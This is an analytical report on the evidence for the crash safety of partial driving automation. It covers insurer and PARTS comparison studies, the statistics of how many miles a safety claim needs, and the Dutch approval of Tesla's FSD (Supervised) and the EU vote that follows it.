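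The distance would be enough to detect a halving of the death rate. That takes 3.4 billion miles, which Tesla's customers passed long ago with FSD, and they drive more than 30 billion miles a year in the United States.

### What NHTSA collects

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report severe crashes they know about that involve level 2 systems. It does not require them to report how many miles the systems drove or how many cars have them, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA describes the order as a way to get early warning of defects, not to compare manufacturers.

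According to Motorhead, the airbag crashes Tesla reported rose by 160% on highways and 186% on other roads in the first nine months of 2026. The newsletter concludes that crashes grew faster than miles. Some of that difference would appear even if the system stayed the same, because the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. At the 2025 crash rates, this shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%. To find out whether the system became worse on either kind of road, a researcher needs the miles for the same months, cars and roads, which the order does not supply.

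The reports are no better for ranking makers. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) examined one set of reports in which 96% of those received through the cars' own data connections were from Tesla and involved no serious injury. A maker whose cars do not report crashes automatically has to rely on customers, the police or lawyers, so it learns of fewer crashes. In this respect, the order puts Tesla at a disadvantage. However, Tesla regularly redacts details of its FSD crashes as confidential business information, and it is the only company that does so, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026).

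In that June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require reporting of miles driven, fleet size, crash severity, road type, operating conditions and the method behind any public safety claim. They also asked whether the agency had ever evaluated Tesla's claims.

These data would make a matched comparison possible. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published an example of the benchmark needed. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) used police reports and traffic data from four states to calculate human crash rates for several cities, broken down by road type (freeway or surface street), crash type and severity. For FSD, the comparison should also include cars of the same age from other makers, as insurance studies with control vehicles try to do.

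Drivers would still choose when to use FSD, however, and adjusting for road and weather categories cannot fully correct for that choice. Tesla could avoid this problem by switching on FSD for free in a random selection of cars and comparing all crashes in those cars, whether or not FSD was active, with all crashes in the others. The five-second rule and drivers' use of FSD on easier miles would no longer matter, because the comparison would include every mile and every crash.

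If drivers used FSD for 30% of their miles and it halved major collisions on those miles, cars with FSD would have 15% fewer major collisions overall. Detecting that difference with 95% confidence and 80% power would take about a billion miles of driving by cars with FSD and another billion by cars without it. At 10,000 miles per car per year, each group would need 100,000 cars for one year, and there are more than three million Teslas in the United States.

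## Insurance and crash studies with comparison groups

Researchers outside a carmaker cannot run a randomised trial of its system, but they can approximate one by comparing crashes among cars of the same model that buyers could order with or without the system. These studies use police reports, insurance claims and odometer readings, so they don't rely on the maker's crash count or choice of comparison. Most such studies of partial automation come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), both American and funded by car insurers. Insurers pay for a crash whichever system was on, so they have less reason than a carmaker to want a particular result.

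### The Rogue and the BMWs

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study, examined two early level 2 systems that require the driver's hands on the wheel. ProPILOT Assist was an option on the Nissan Rogue, a small SUV, from model year 2018. Driving Assistant Plus was an option on many BMWs of model years 2013 to 2017. Nissan and BMW supplied lists of the features on each car, and Cicchino matched them to police-reported crashes in 17 states.

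HLDI estimated exposure in miles by multiplying average daily distances, calculated from pairs of odometer readings, by the number of days the cars were insured. The published crash rates imply that the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist drove about 0.8 billion miles and the BMWs with Driving Assistant Plus about 0.9 billion.

Cicchino counted only crashes that the systems might prevent, on limited-access roads (motorways and similar roads without junctions), where drivers mostly use them. These were rear-end crashes in which the study car hit the one in front, and crashes after a car drifted out of its lane. For rear-end crashes, the Rogue's figures were:

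| Equipment | Crashes on limited-access roads | Per 100 million miles | Crashes on roads with limits up to 35 mph | Per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 525 | 15.9 | 597 | 18.1 |
| Emergency braking | 422 | 11.7 | 432 | 12.0 |
| Emergency braking and adaptive cruise control | 107 | 10.7 | 121 | 12.1 |
| Emergency braking and ProPILOT Assist | 73 | 8.9 | 54 | 6.6 |

(Both rates divide by all the miles the cars drove, because an odometer does not record the type of road.)

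After adjustment for state, model year and the driver's age and gender, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer rear-end crashes on limited-access roads than Rogues with no system, and those with emergency braking alone had 49% fewer. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer of these crashes than those with emergency braking alone (95% interval 0 to 45%), which is the fair comparison. For lane-departure crashes, the reference group had lane departure prevention, which briefly steers a drifting car back. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 25% fewer of these crashes than that group (0 to 44%). The BMWs with Driving Assistant Plus had 11% fewer, with an interval from 32% fewer to 17% more.

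Much of the Rogue's apparent benefit must come from something about the cars or their owners other than ProPILOT Assist. Drivers rarely use the system on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, and at such speeds it steers only behind another vehicle. If it were preventing the crashes, the difference should have mostly disappeared on those roads. Instead, the right-hand side of the table shows that it grew, to 43% fewer rear-end crashes (20 to 59%) and 31% fewer lane departures (7 to 49%).

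Dividing the highway ratio by the low-speed ratio roughly corrects for that factor. The result is 1.30 (0.74/0.57) for rear-end crashes, with an interval of about 0.8 to 2.0, and 1.09 for lane departures, with an interval of about 0.7 to 1.7. Neither result shows an extra benefit where the system works, although both intervals are consistent with a modest one.

Headlights are one possible explanation for the difference. Rogues came with headlights that IIHS rated either poor or acceptable, and the data do not show which headlights each car had. The gap in lane departures was 43% in the dark and 13% in daylight, according to slides by Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*. People who pay extra for the system may also drive differently.

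The low-speed check is not decisive either. If ProPILOT Assist owners drove 36% of their miles on limited-access roads and other Rogue owners drove 26%, the national share for interstates in 2021, then after adjusting for miles driven on each kind of road, the highway ratio would be about a fifth lower than the low-speed ratio. The system would look useful again. Cicchino had no data on the mix of roads and lists this as a limitation.

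The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later oversimplified the study's findings. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) reported that level 2 systems were not associated with lower crash rates. That is a fair reading of the BMW result, but the Rogues did crash less, although the pattern did not suggest that the system was the reason.

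### Claims per insured year

HLDI had already studied the same cars in 2021, using insurance claims per insured vehicle year (one car insured for one year). Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, which is the typical claim after a driver hits the car in front. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist lowered the rate further.

Among the BMWs, emergency braking cut these claims by 13%, and emergency braking with adaptive cruise control cut them by 25%. Adding Driving Assistant Plus did not reduce them further. The extra reduction with adaptive cruise control may not be due to that feature, because Cicchino found that BMW had sold two different emergency braking systems. Cars without adaptive cruise control had a radar-based system that on some models worked only up to 35 mph, while cars with it had a radar and camera system that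 worked at all speeds. Cicchino therefore left the BMWs' rear-end crashes out of the IIHS study.

Option packages often cause this problem. An earlier analysis, HLDI (2019), found significantly lower insurance losses for cars with the whole Driving Assistant Plus package than for cars without it. The package included emergency braking, which accounts for most of the reduction, so quoting the result as a benefit of partial automation would be misleading.

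Claims include crashes that nobody reports to the police. But many of those happen in car parks, where level 2 systems are off, and a count per insured year ignores how far each car went. The average cost of a claim can also mislead. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*, an article on HLDI's study of Mazdas, reports that most feature bundles raised the average claim, though overall losses still fell. The average rose because sensors are expensive to replace and the features mainly prevent slow, cheap crashes.

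HLDI has also studied the Tesla Model 3, Cadillac's Super Cruise and Audi's Traffic Jam Assist. For the 2019 Model 3, Moore uses four control groups, starting with all midsize luxury four-door cars and narrowing to those of similar price with standard emergency braking. These comparisons are more demanding than Tesla's own comparison with the average American vehicle. In a separate study, Leslie and colleagues (2022) compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise on limited-access highways and found no meaningful difference in crash risk.

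Cicchino concludes that partial automation should count as a convenience feature until strong evidence shows otherwise. IIHS president David Harkey went further in IIHS (2024), comparing it to power windows or heated seats. The evidence supports Cicchino's conclusion better than Harkey's comparison, because the studies covered few crashes and early systems that Nissan and BMW have since replaced.

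### Emergency braking as the benchmark

The same kind of study finds a large effect where there is one. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools data from carmakers and NHTSA, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation does the analysis. For PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine makers supplied equipment lists for 98 million vehicles, which MITRE linked to police reports from 16 states. The results cover the crash type that each system addresses:

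| System | Crash type | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49% | 48 to 50% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 9% | 3 to 14% |
| Lane departure warning only | Single vehicle leaving the road | 2% | −1 to 5% |
| Warning and lane keeping | Single vehicle leaving the road | 5% | 3 to 8% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Single vehicle leaving the road | 4% | 1 to 8% |

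Adding lane centring to adaptive cruise control makes it level 2, and cars with lane centring did no better than cars with lane keeping alone.

PARTS had no mileage data for this study, so it measured exposure by how often other drivers ran into the back of a car. That depends mainly on how much the car is on the road, and hardly on its own lane systems. Cars with lane centring had 17,819 road departures and 131,119 such collisions, a ratio of 0.136. Cars with no lane system had 133,761 and 586,899, a ratio of 0.228. On these raw counts, lane centring is associated with 40% fewer road departures. After adjustment for differences in drivers, roads, weather and vehicles, the reduction is 4%. Nearly all of the raw gap comes from the cars being newer, who buys them and where they are driven, so comparisons that leave out such factors can mislead.

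PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used odometer readings from 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups to test the method. Vehicles with emergency braking had 6,104 rear-end crashes in 66.8 billion miles, and those without it had 5,213 in 23.7 billion. The adjusted reduction in the crash rate was 50% (47 to 53%), close to the 48% found by the method that counts how often vehicles are hit from behind.

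Lane systems were estimated to reduce crashes by 13%, but the interval ran from 40% fewer crashes to 25% more, despite 75 billion miles of driving. With 2,352 crashes in one group and 773 in the other, chance alone would make the estimate uncertain by only about 8% either way. The published interval is more than four times as wide, probably because nearly all recent cars have the systems and older ones lack them, which leaves few cars of the same age to compare. More miles from the newest models would not fix that shortage.

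Emergency braking has continued to look effective in later work. NHTSA's overview page *PARTS* gives a 55% reduction in rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries, approaching 60% for newer models. The latest PARTS study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked for conditions in which cars with a system appear unusually often among crashes, and did not estimate effectiveness again. These conditions were older drivers, curves and wintry roads for emergency braking, and drivers aged 65 and over and roads with three lanes or with five or more for the combination of lane keeping and centring.

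Makers take part on condition that nobody can identify their results, so the studies pool good and poor level 2 systems into a single average. Tesla supplied no data for these studies, although NHTSA now lists it as a contributor to the partnership.

### A car with the system is not a car using it

All these studies record which features a car had when it left the factory, not whether the driver used them. This matters little for emergency braking, which nearly all drivers leave on. But in dealership checks that Moore cites, lane departure prevention was on in only 51% of cars in 2018, but 87% in 2024. If half of the drivers counted in the 5% figure for lane keeping had it on, the effect in their cars would be nearer 10%.

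Drivers use Level 2 systems for far less of their driving. In a field test of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers used it for 8 to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version, and individual use ranged from 0.2 to 65%. General Motors owners who used Super Cruise had it on for an average of 40% of the miles where it was available, but in 28% of the cars with the system, it was never turned on.

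Partial use dilutes any effect. If a system prevents 20% of crashes while it is on, and it is on for 15% of a car's miles, crashes fall by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%. Detecting that takes a very large study. By RAND's formula, extended to two equally large groups with crash rates H without the system and λ with it, each group needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)²·(H + λ)/(H − λ)²

miles for 95% confidence and 80% power. PARTS recorded 2.17 vehicles in crashes per million miles, so the 3% requires about 6.2 billion miles in each group. The 15% may also be unusually safe miles. Interstates carried 26% of American mileage in 2021 but only 10% of crashes, which dilutes the effect further:

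| Effect of the system | Fall in all crashes | Miles in each group | Cars in each group for one year, at 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every mile | 20% | 0.13 billion | 13,000 |
| 20% on 15% of miles, at average risk | 3% | 6.2 billion | 620,000 |
| 20% on 15% of miles, all on interstates | 1.2% | 43 billion | 4.3 million |
| 20% of the rear-end and lane departure crashes on interstates, with the system on for half of the miles there | 0.6% | 158 billion | 16 million |

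The last row uses Cicchino's figure that only 6% of police-reported crashes are of these kinds and happen on interstates. Counting only those crashes raises the effect from 0.6% to 10% and cuts the distance needed from 158 billion to about 9 billion miles per group. That is why the IIHS study was so selective about which crashes it counted, but its Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had covered less than a tenth of the 9 billion miles.

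A study with an interval as wide as the one for the Rogue's rear-end crashes has an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if the reduction is about 32% or more. A perfect system that drivers used for a fifth of their highway miles would reduce these crashes by 20%, which the study would probably have missed. The apparent 26% reduction is also hard to attribute to ProPILOT Assist, because the system would have had to prevent every rear-end crash while it was on, and drivers would have had to use it for a quarter of their highway driving.

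Driverless cars avoid this dilution because the automation drives every mile. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas. For level 2, Cicchino and PARTS both call for data that show when the system was on. Such data would remove the dilution, but comparisons of miles with the system on and off would again be affected by when drivers choose to use it, as Tesla's figures are.

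### The driver's attention

If drivers watch a better system less closely, as UNECE warns, crashes may not fall when the system improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes one dangerous mistake per 1,000 miles and its driver fails to correct one in 1,000 of them. That gives one crash per million miles. The next version makes one mistake per 10,000 miles, so someone who drives it 10,000 miles a year sees one mistake a year instead of ten. If the driver now misses one in 100, the crash rate stays the same, and if they miss one in 50, it doubles.

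There is good evidence that attention falls when drivers use partial automation. Several on-road studies that Cicchino reviews found that these drivers do other tasks more often than when driving manually, and look away from the road more often and for longer. One of the studies followed drivers for four weeks. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated how well 14 level 2 systems prevent inattention and misuse. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor.

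The two crashes that NTSB investigated show how the safeguards can fail. Both happened at night in early 2024 and involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E in Ford's hands-free mode, BlueCruise. Near San Antonio, the Ford hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed its driver. The Ford's driver had been looking at the infotainment screen. A camera watches the driver's eyes, but a brief glance at the road was enough to restart its alarm timer. In Philadelphia, a driver under the influence of drugs or alcohol hit two stopped cars at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing two people. NTSB thinks she was probably using a phone, and the camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. In both cases the car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the obstacle, so an attentive driver would have had a chance to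 avoid it.

Two crashes are too few to estimate a rate, and there is also evidence against the worry. Road and simulator tests found that drivers with adaptive cruise control keep longer gaps and tailgate less. In a study of Cadillac drivers, LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) found that, under similar conditions, hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than with cruise control alone or in manual driving. NTSB also cites research suggesting that drivers pay less attention in situations they consider less risky. If they judge those situations well, longer glances away from the road need not cause proportionally more crashes.

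None of the comparisons above found significantly more crashes in cars with partial automation either. But dilution can hide harm as well as benefit. If a system doubled the risk of a lane departure crash while it was on, and it was on for 15% of highway miles, the rate of these crashes on highways would rise by 15%. The interval for the BMWs extends to a 17% increase, so it doesn't rule out an effect of that size.

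## The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised driving system

Studies with comparison groups can need billions of miles of driving to detect a modest benefit, and a regulator deciding on a new level 2 system cannot wait for that much data. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars and NHTSA checks them afterwards, but in the European Union an authority has to approve the system first. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was the first in Europe to approve Tesla's FSD (Supervised), on 10 April 2026, after about 18 months of tests. It has since published distances of 1.8 million km driven before the approval and 24 million km driven in the first ten weeks of customer use.

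### The legal route

European authorities can approve level 2 systems under UN Regulation No 171, but FSD does things that the regulation does not allow. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law makes room for such technology. The maker has to show that it is at least as safe as the current requirements, as the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains. In its evidence file, Tesla asked for five exemptions:

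- On highways, FSD may start manoeuvres itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, provided that a camera can watch the driver.
- It may do the same on all other roads.
- It may start a manoeuvre even if the car has just warned the driver to pay attention.
- It may corner harder than the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration.
- In certain cases it may exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

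Tesla argues that FSD drives using a neural network that learned to imitate good human drivers, and that rules written for predictable, separate functions do not suit FSD.

RDW's approval applies only in the Netherlands until the member states vote on it, although each of them may recognise it earlier. FSD was not the first hands-free system in Europe. RDW points to a BMW system for motorways and to Ford's BlueCruise, which also came through Article 39. (NTSB investigated two fatal American crashes with BlueCruise.)

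The legal test compares FSD with other approved systems, not with people driving by hand. In April RDW wrote that strict driver monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it called the system "at least as safe". The weaker wording fits the legal test better, and RDW has not explained the change.

### What UN Regulation No 171 requires

UNECE bases the assessment on an audit of the maker's safety documents, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring by the maker once customers use the system. The combination is meant to make up for situations that nobody tests directly. UNECE's outline of the assessment gives no number of kilometres, and RDW has not presented its 1.8 million km as a threshold that Tesla had to reach.

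A test distance would fit the requirements poorly, partly because of how they are worded. Some begin "the system shall", and the system has to meet these in every relevant test. Others begin "the system shall aim to", because outside disturbances may sometimes prevent success. To turn one of these into a distance, a tester would first have to choose a tolerable failure rate, as in the ISO 21448 example. A third group begins "the system shall be designed to", and the authority checks these mainly by examining the design.

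UNECE also relies on a camera or steering-wheel sensor to keep the driver involved. It concedes that such monitoring detects only physical signs, such as eyes off the road, and cannot detect whether a driver who looks attentive is thinking about something else.

After approval, Tesla has to report safety-critical incidents to RDW and submit performance reports at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026). RDW has temporarily raised the reporting frequency to monthly. A collision severe enough to meet UNECE's definition counts if the system is in "on" mode, which includes stand-by, so a crash can count even if the system was not steering at impact.

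### The 1.8 million test kilometres

RDW described its tests in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate in June 2026. Its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. They also used data from 1.8 million km driven with FSD in Europe.

One car would have had to average 600 km/h to cover 1.8 million km in 3,000 hours, so most of that distance must come from Tesla's own test cars. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected and analysed the data. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) gave the distance as 1.6 million km and mentioned more than 400 individual requirements. Tesla's evidence file lists 793,000 miles (1.28 million km) in eight European countries, with no collisions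 "due to FSD (Supervised) performance".

If there were no collisions of any kind in 1.8 million km, the collision rate would be below one per 600,000 km at 95% confidence. This limit is weak because manually driven Teslas with active safety features in North America have a major collision only about once per 3.17 million km. At that rate, drivers would have a 57% chance of covering 1.8 million km without a major collision. If Tesla's system had half that rate, Tesla would need about 62 million test kilometres to have an 80% chance of showing that the system beats the manual rate.

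The words "due to FSD performance" weaken the result further, because somebody has to decide the cause of each collision. Engineers who know the system's faults also supervise it better than most customers would.

Tesla's other European evidence counts encounters instead of kilometres. Its cars drove fixed routes in six cities and met more than 230,000 predefined situations, such as a roundabout or a cyclist who had priority. The company reports no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. By the zero-failure formula, the rate of safety-critical events is below one per 77,000 encounters. However, the formula assumes that encounters are independent, and a car on a fixed route meets the same roundabouts repeatedly. Tesla also reports a pass rate of 98.9% for 6,974 roundabout tests, so the system did not pass about 77 of them.

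RDW's most useful step was choosing a better comparison group than the average American vehicle. It compared the European test cars with recent Teslas that lacked FSD but met European safety rules, so both groups had modern emergency braking. It has not published the results or said which events it compared.

Those events can hardly have been major collisions, since the distance was too short to include enough of them. Events such as emergency braking are frequent enough, and Tesla reports 77 to 97% fewer of them with FSD in Europe. But if the system misses an obstacle and the driver avoids it gently, the data contain no such event. A count of how often drivers had to take over would help fill this gap.

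### The letter of November 2024

Tesla had opened the approval process with a letter to RDW in November 2024. In it, the company linked to its own safety report and wrote that wider use of the system "leads to safer roads", according to NL Times. On 15 June 2026 Reuters published its article on the report's statistics, which researchers considered misleading.

The transport minister, Vincent Karremans, answered questions about the article in parliament the next day. According to the transcript, Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, he conceded that Tesla's figures were open to question and that his staff had told him so, but he said that RDW had not used them in its assessment. He refused to ask the European Transport Safety Council for its view and did not promise to share the data, which might be commercially sensitive.

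RDW gave a similar answer, denying that Tesla had misled it and saying that it had relied partly on Tesla's data but also on its own tests (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). The minister and RDW can both be right, because the disputed figures are American, while RDW describes a comparison of cars in Europe.

In April, RDW had already given a stronger reason to set the American figures aside when it wrote that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, since they use different software and have different functions. This applies to all of Tesla's North American data, including the figures by road type that are the best evidence in its favour. Tesla's file presents those collision rates as part of the general safety case for all five exemptions. RDW has not said how much weight it gave them. If it gave them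 none, the road evidence for the approval is 1.8 million km rather than billions.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch approval file is sealed, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold software details, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of collisions, the distances and the definitions.

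### 24 million kilometres without a "relevant" incident

RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". At the end of November, San Vicente (2026) reported in *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »* that RDW had still not had to act on a relevant incident.

The distance averages 600 km per car over 67 days. A car that covers 15,000 km a year would drive about 2,750 km in that time, so the 24 million km were probably driven with the system on, although RDW does not say so. Most of the drivers were new to the system, and 600 km is too short to show whether they become less watchful as they get used to it.

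If "no relevant incidents" meant no events at all, the event rate would be below one per 8 million km at 95% confidence. RDW has not defined the term. The minister spoke of "noemenswaardige" (noteworthy) incidents, which is no clearer. The possible meanings lead to very different conclusions:

| What RDW may mean by no relevant incidents | What 24 million km would show |
|---|---|
| No collisions at all | Fewer than one collision per 8 million km |
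| No collisions with an injury or a deployed airbag | Fewer than one such collision per 8 million km |
| No collisions caused by the system | Fewer than one per 8 million km, if RDW judged every cause correctly |
| No incident that required RDW to act | No limit on the collision rate |

Tesla's own figures practically rule out the first meaning. EVwire reports three collisions in 7.0 million km of Dutch driving with FSD, apparently from the first weeks after approval. That is one per 2.3 million km, and the upper limit of the collision rate at 95% confidence is one per 0.9 million km. At the average rate, 24 million km would include about ten collisions. They may all have been minor, or other drivers may have caused them.

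The result would be impressive under the second meaning. Drivers would be expected to have 7.6 major collisions in 24 million km at the North American rate for manually driven Teslas. Even at the rate Tesla reports for FSD in North America, they would be expected to have three, and the chance of none would be only 5%. Either Dutch roads are safer than American ones, which is plausible, or RDW's term excludes some serious collisions. RDW could settle this by publishing the number of safety-critical occurrences under UNECE's definition, which Tesla already has to report.

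The Dutch fleet's 24 million km are too few to show whether the system reduces deaths. At the German rate of one fatal accident per 210 million km, ordinary drivers would have 0.11 fatal accidents on average over that distance, and an 89% chance of having none. Driving it without a fatal accident would show an improvement only if Dutch roads were about 26 times as deadly as German ones. Showing an improvement on the German rate would take 630 million km without a fatal accident, which the fleet would need nearly five years to drive at the pace of its first ten weeks.

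The distance has grown since June, and at the same pace it would have passed 80 million km by the end of November, but the reports still use the figure of 24 million. If RDW published the current distance with a count of collisions by severity, those figures would be better evidence on crashes than the approval process could supply.

Matta's *150 vs. 1* reports one collision with FSD off motorways in Belgium and 150 in manually driven Teslas, but not the distances driven. If FSD drove one in every 150 of the kilometres Teslas covered there, the two collision rates are about the same. The counts would show a lower rate for FSD at 95% confidence only if they cover the same months and FSD drove more than about 3% of those kilometres.

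### The lower speed margin

Drivers in Europe could at first set FSD to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which allowed 120 km/h on a road with a limit of 80. Traficom reports that the margin exists because the system sometimes misreads the limit and would then drive too slowly, and because a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. The agency noted that the margin also makes deliberate speeding possible, and that speeding is very common in Finland. The car adapts its speed to the situation, so it does not always drive as fast as the setting allows.

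In early November 2026, RDW approved several changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut in the speed margin from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). The margin now resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car, and other speed-related functions are off by default, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Less than two weeks later, RDW approved further limits, including a requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to San Vicente's *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (2026).

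RDW concluded that the changes in early November would not harm the system's driving or have unexpected effects, and left the approval document as it was. This settles the legal question, but not whether the earlier kilometres still count as evidence, because the zero-failure formula assumes that the system does not change.

Considering only the change in speed margin, most of the kilometres driven before November should still count. The cut removes some of the system's possible behaviour and adds none, so a kilometre driven within 10% of the limit before November is still a sample of what the car does now. Faster kilometres can be excluded. If, hypothetically, they made up a fifth of the 24 million km, 19.2 million would remain, and the upper bound on the event rate for a record without events would rise from one per 8 million km to one per 6.4 million.

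Drivers may react to the lower margin by pressing the accelerator or by switching FSD off on some roads, which changes the mix of driving. If slow cars disrupt traffic, as Tesla argues, the new setting might also cause some conflicts that the old one avoided. Both effects are probably smaller than the benefit of lower speeds, but only new data can show this.

Changes to the neural network are a much bigger problem. Engineers can identify the kilometres that a speed cap affects, but retraining a network may change its behaviour anywhere, including in situations it used to handle well. RDW approved software version 2026.3.6, according to The Next Web. Tesla almost certainly changed the software during the 18 months of testing, and RDW has not published how the 1.8 million km divide between versions. If cars drove only the last quarter of that distance with the final version, the strict distance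 is 450,000 km, and a record without events would put the upper limit on the event rate at one per 150,000 km.

Distance driven with earlier software versions deserves some credit, as an earlier model's distance does in a Bayesian test, and by Littlewood and Wright's rule the failures of those versions have to count too. UNECE already requires an identification number for software relevant to the approval. A maker could use this number to publish distance and collisions for each version, so that readers could choose how much of the earlier distance to accept.

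### The objections and the case for approval

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit organisation in Brussels, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC objected to RDW's statement that correct use of the system makes a positive contribution to road safety. Citing the IIHS and HLDI research, it argued that there was no convincing evidence of a benefit beyond that of emergency braking and lane departure prevention, which European rules already require in new cars. The research covered earlier and simpler systems, so it is weak evidence that FSD has no benefit, but it supports ETSC's demand that RDW show a benefit.

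RDW chose the right comparison group for answering this, because the recent European Teslas without FSD had those mandatory systems. But ETSC asked for the evidence, and RDW has published only its conclusion.

ETSC's nine questions included how the car detects that a driver's hands are free, whether it can detect a phone in them, how much longer drivers take to react with their hands off the wheel, and how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. Traficom is also concerned that a driver who takes over has to find a wheel that may be turning, and that some Teslas have an unusually shaped one. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 m in each second this takes. If the delay leaves drivers unable to correct some of the system's errors, the rate of harm rises even though the system makes no more errors than before.

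Other questions concerned driving at night, tests in other EU countries, and two NHTSA investigations, one into whether FSD detects when glare or dirt has impaired its cameras and one into traffic violations such as running red lights. In its June explanation, RDW answered the question about monitoring by citing the monthly reports, and mentioned varied roads and extreme weather, but not night driving or the American investigations.

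The best independent case for approval also comes from the Finnish agency Traficom, which had not decided whether to recognise the Dutch approval when it published its assessment in June. Traficom does not dispute the safety benefits that Tesla advertises. It says the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver, reacts faster in many situations and has coped with difficult weather, and it sees great potential to reduce accidents caused by human error. Tesla's own drivers have tested FSD in Finland for several years. However, Traficom's assessment of the benefits is a judgement about potential, and it gives no rates. The agency also wants to be sure that drivers can correct FSD on winding Finnish roads, where the system may overtake slower cars with a limited view ahead.

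The minister made a weaker argument in parliament, saying that self-driving cars do not get tired, drunk or distracted by a phone. FSD still needs a sober and alert driver, so his argument applies to future cars that need no supervision.

Another argument for the Dutch decision is practical: a regulator who required proof of fewer deaths before sale would run into the approval trap. Approval with monthly reporting lets evidence accumulate under supervision, much like Wachenfeld's proposal for limited sales. However, RDW has not published a cap on the number of cars. It also has not published a collision rate at which it would intervene, so outsiders cannot tell what monitoring results would lead it to stop the system.

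### The EU vote

By mid-June, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had followed the Dutch approval, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. In October, Latvia became the tenth EU country to allow the system. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population.

Germany had offered its support if Tesla renamed the system and capped the speed margin at 10%, and the November changes met both conditions. Sweden and France had also questioned the 50% margin. Italy supports an EU approval, although it has not allowed the system on its own roads. If Germany and Italy join the ten countries in voting for approval, Tesla will still need three more countries.

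Traficom had expected the vote in October. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, the member states may now vote at a committee meeting on 15 December. The committee's discussions are confidential. If the committee agrees, the European Commission will have to adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years. Other carmakers could then use the same exemptions.

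## Using supervised miles as evidence for driving without supervision

Every distance discussed so far was driven by a driver and a system together. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also named distances after which the car should be able to operate without the driver. Tesla's customers have now driven that far with FSD but still have to supervise it.

### Six billion miles, then ten billion

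In its *Master Plan, Part Deux* (reprinted in CleanTechnica, July 2016), Tesla expected regulators around the world to want about 6 billion miles (10 billion km) of driving before they approved true self-driving. Its cars were then collecting just over 3 million miles a day, and at that rate 6 billion miles would take five and a half years. Musk repeated the estimate years later, while owners were using a test version of FSD, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles*.

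On 8 January 2026 Musk gave a higher figure, writing that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity" (quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*). By then Tesla's customers had driven more than 6 billion miles with FSD. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) points out that Musk was commenting on Nvidia's plans for self-driving cars and implying that Nvidia was years behind.

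Tesla's fleet reached 10 billion miles with FSD on 4 May 2026, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). Carscoops reported that customers had driven about 3.7 billion of those miles in cities and were adding 29 million miles a day to the total. At that pace the total would have reached about 16 billion by early December.

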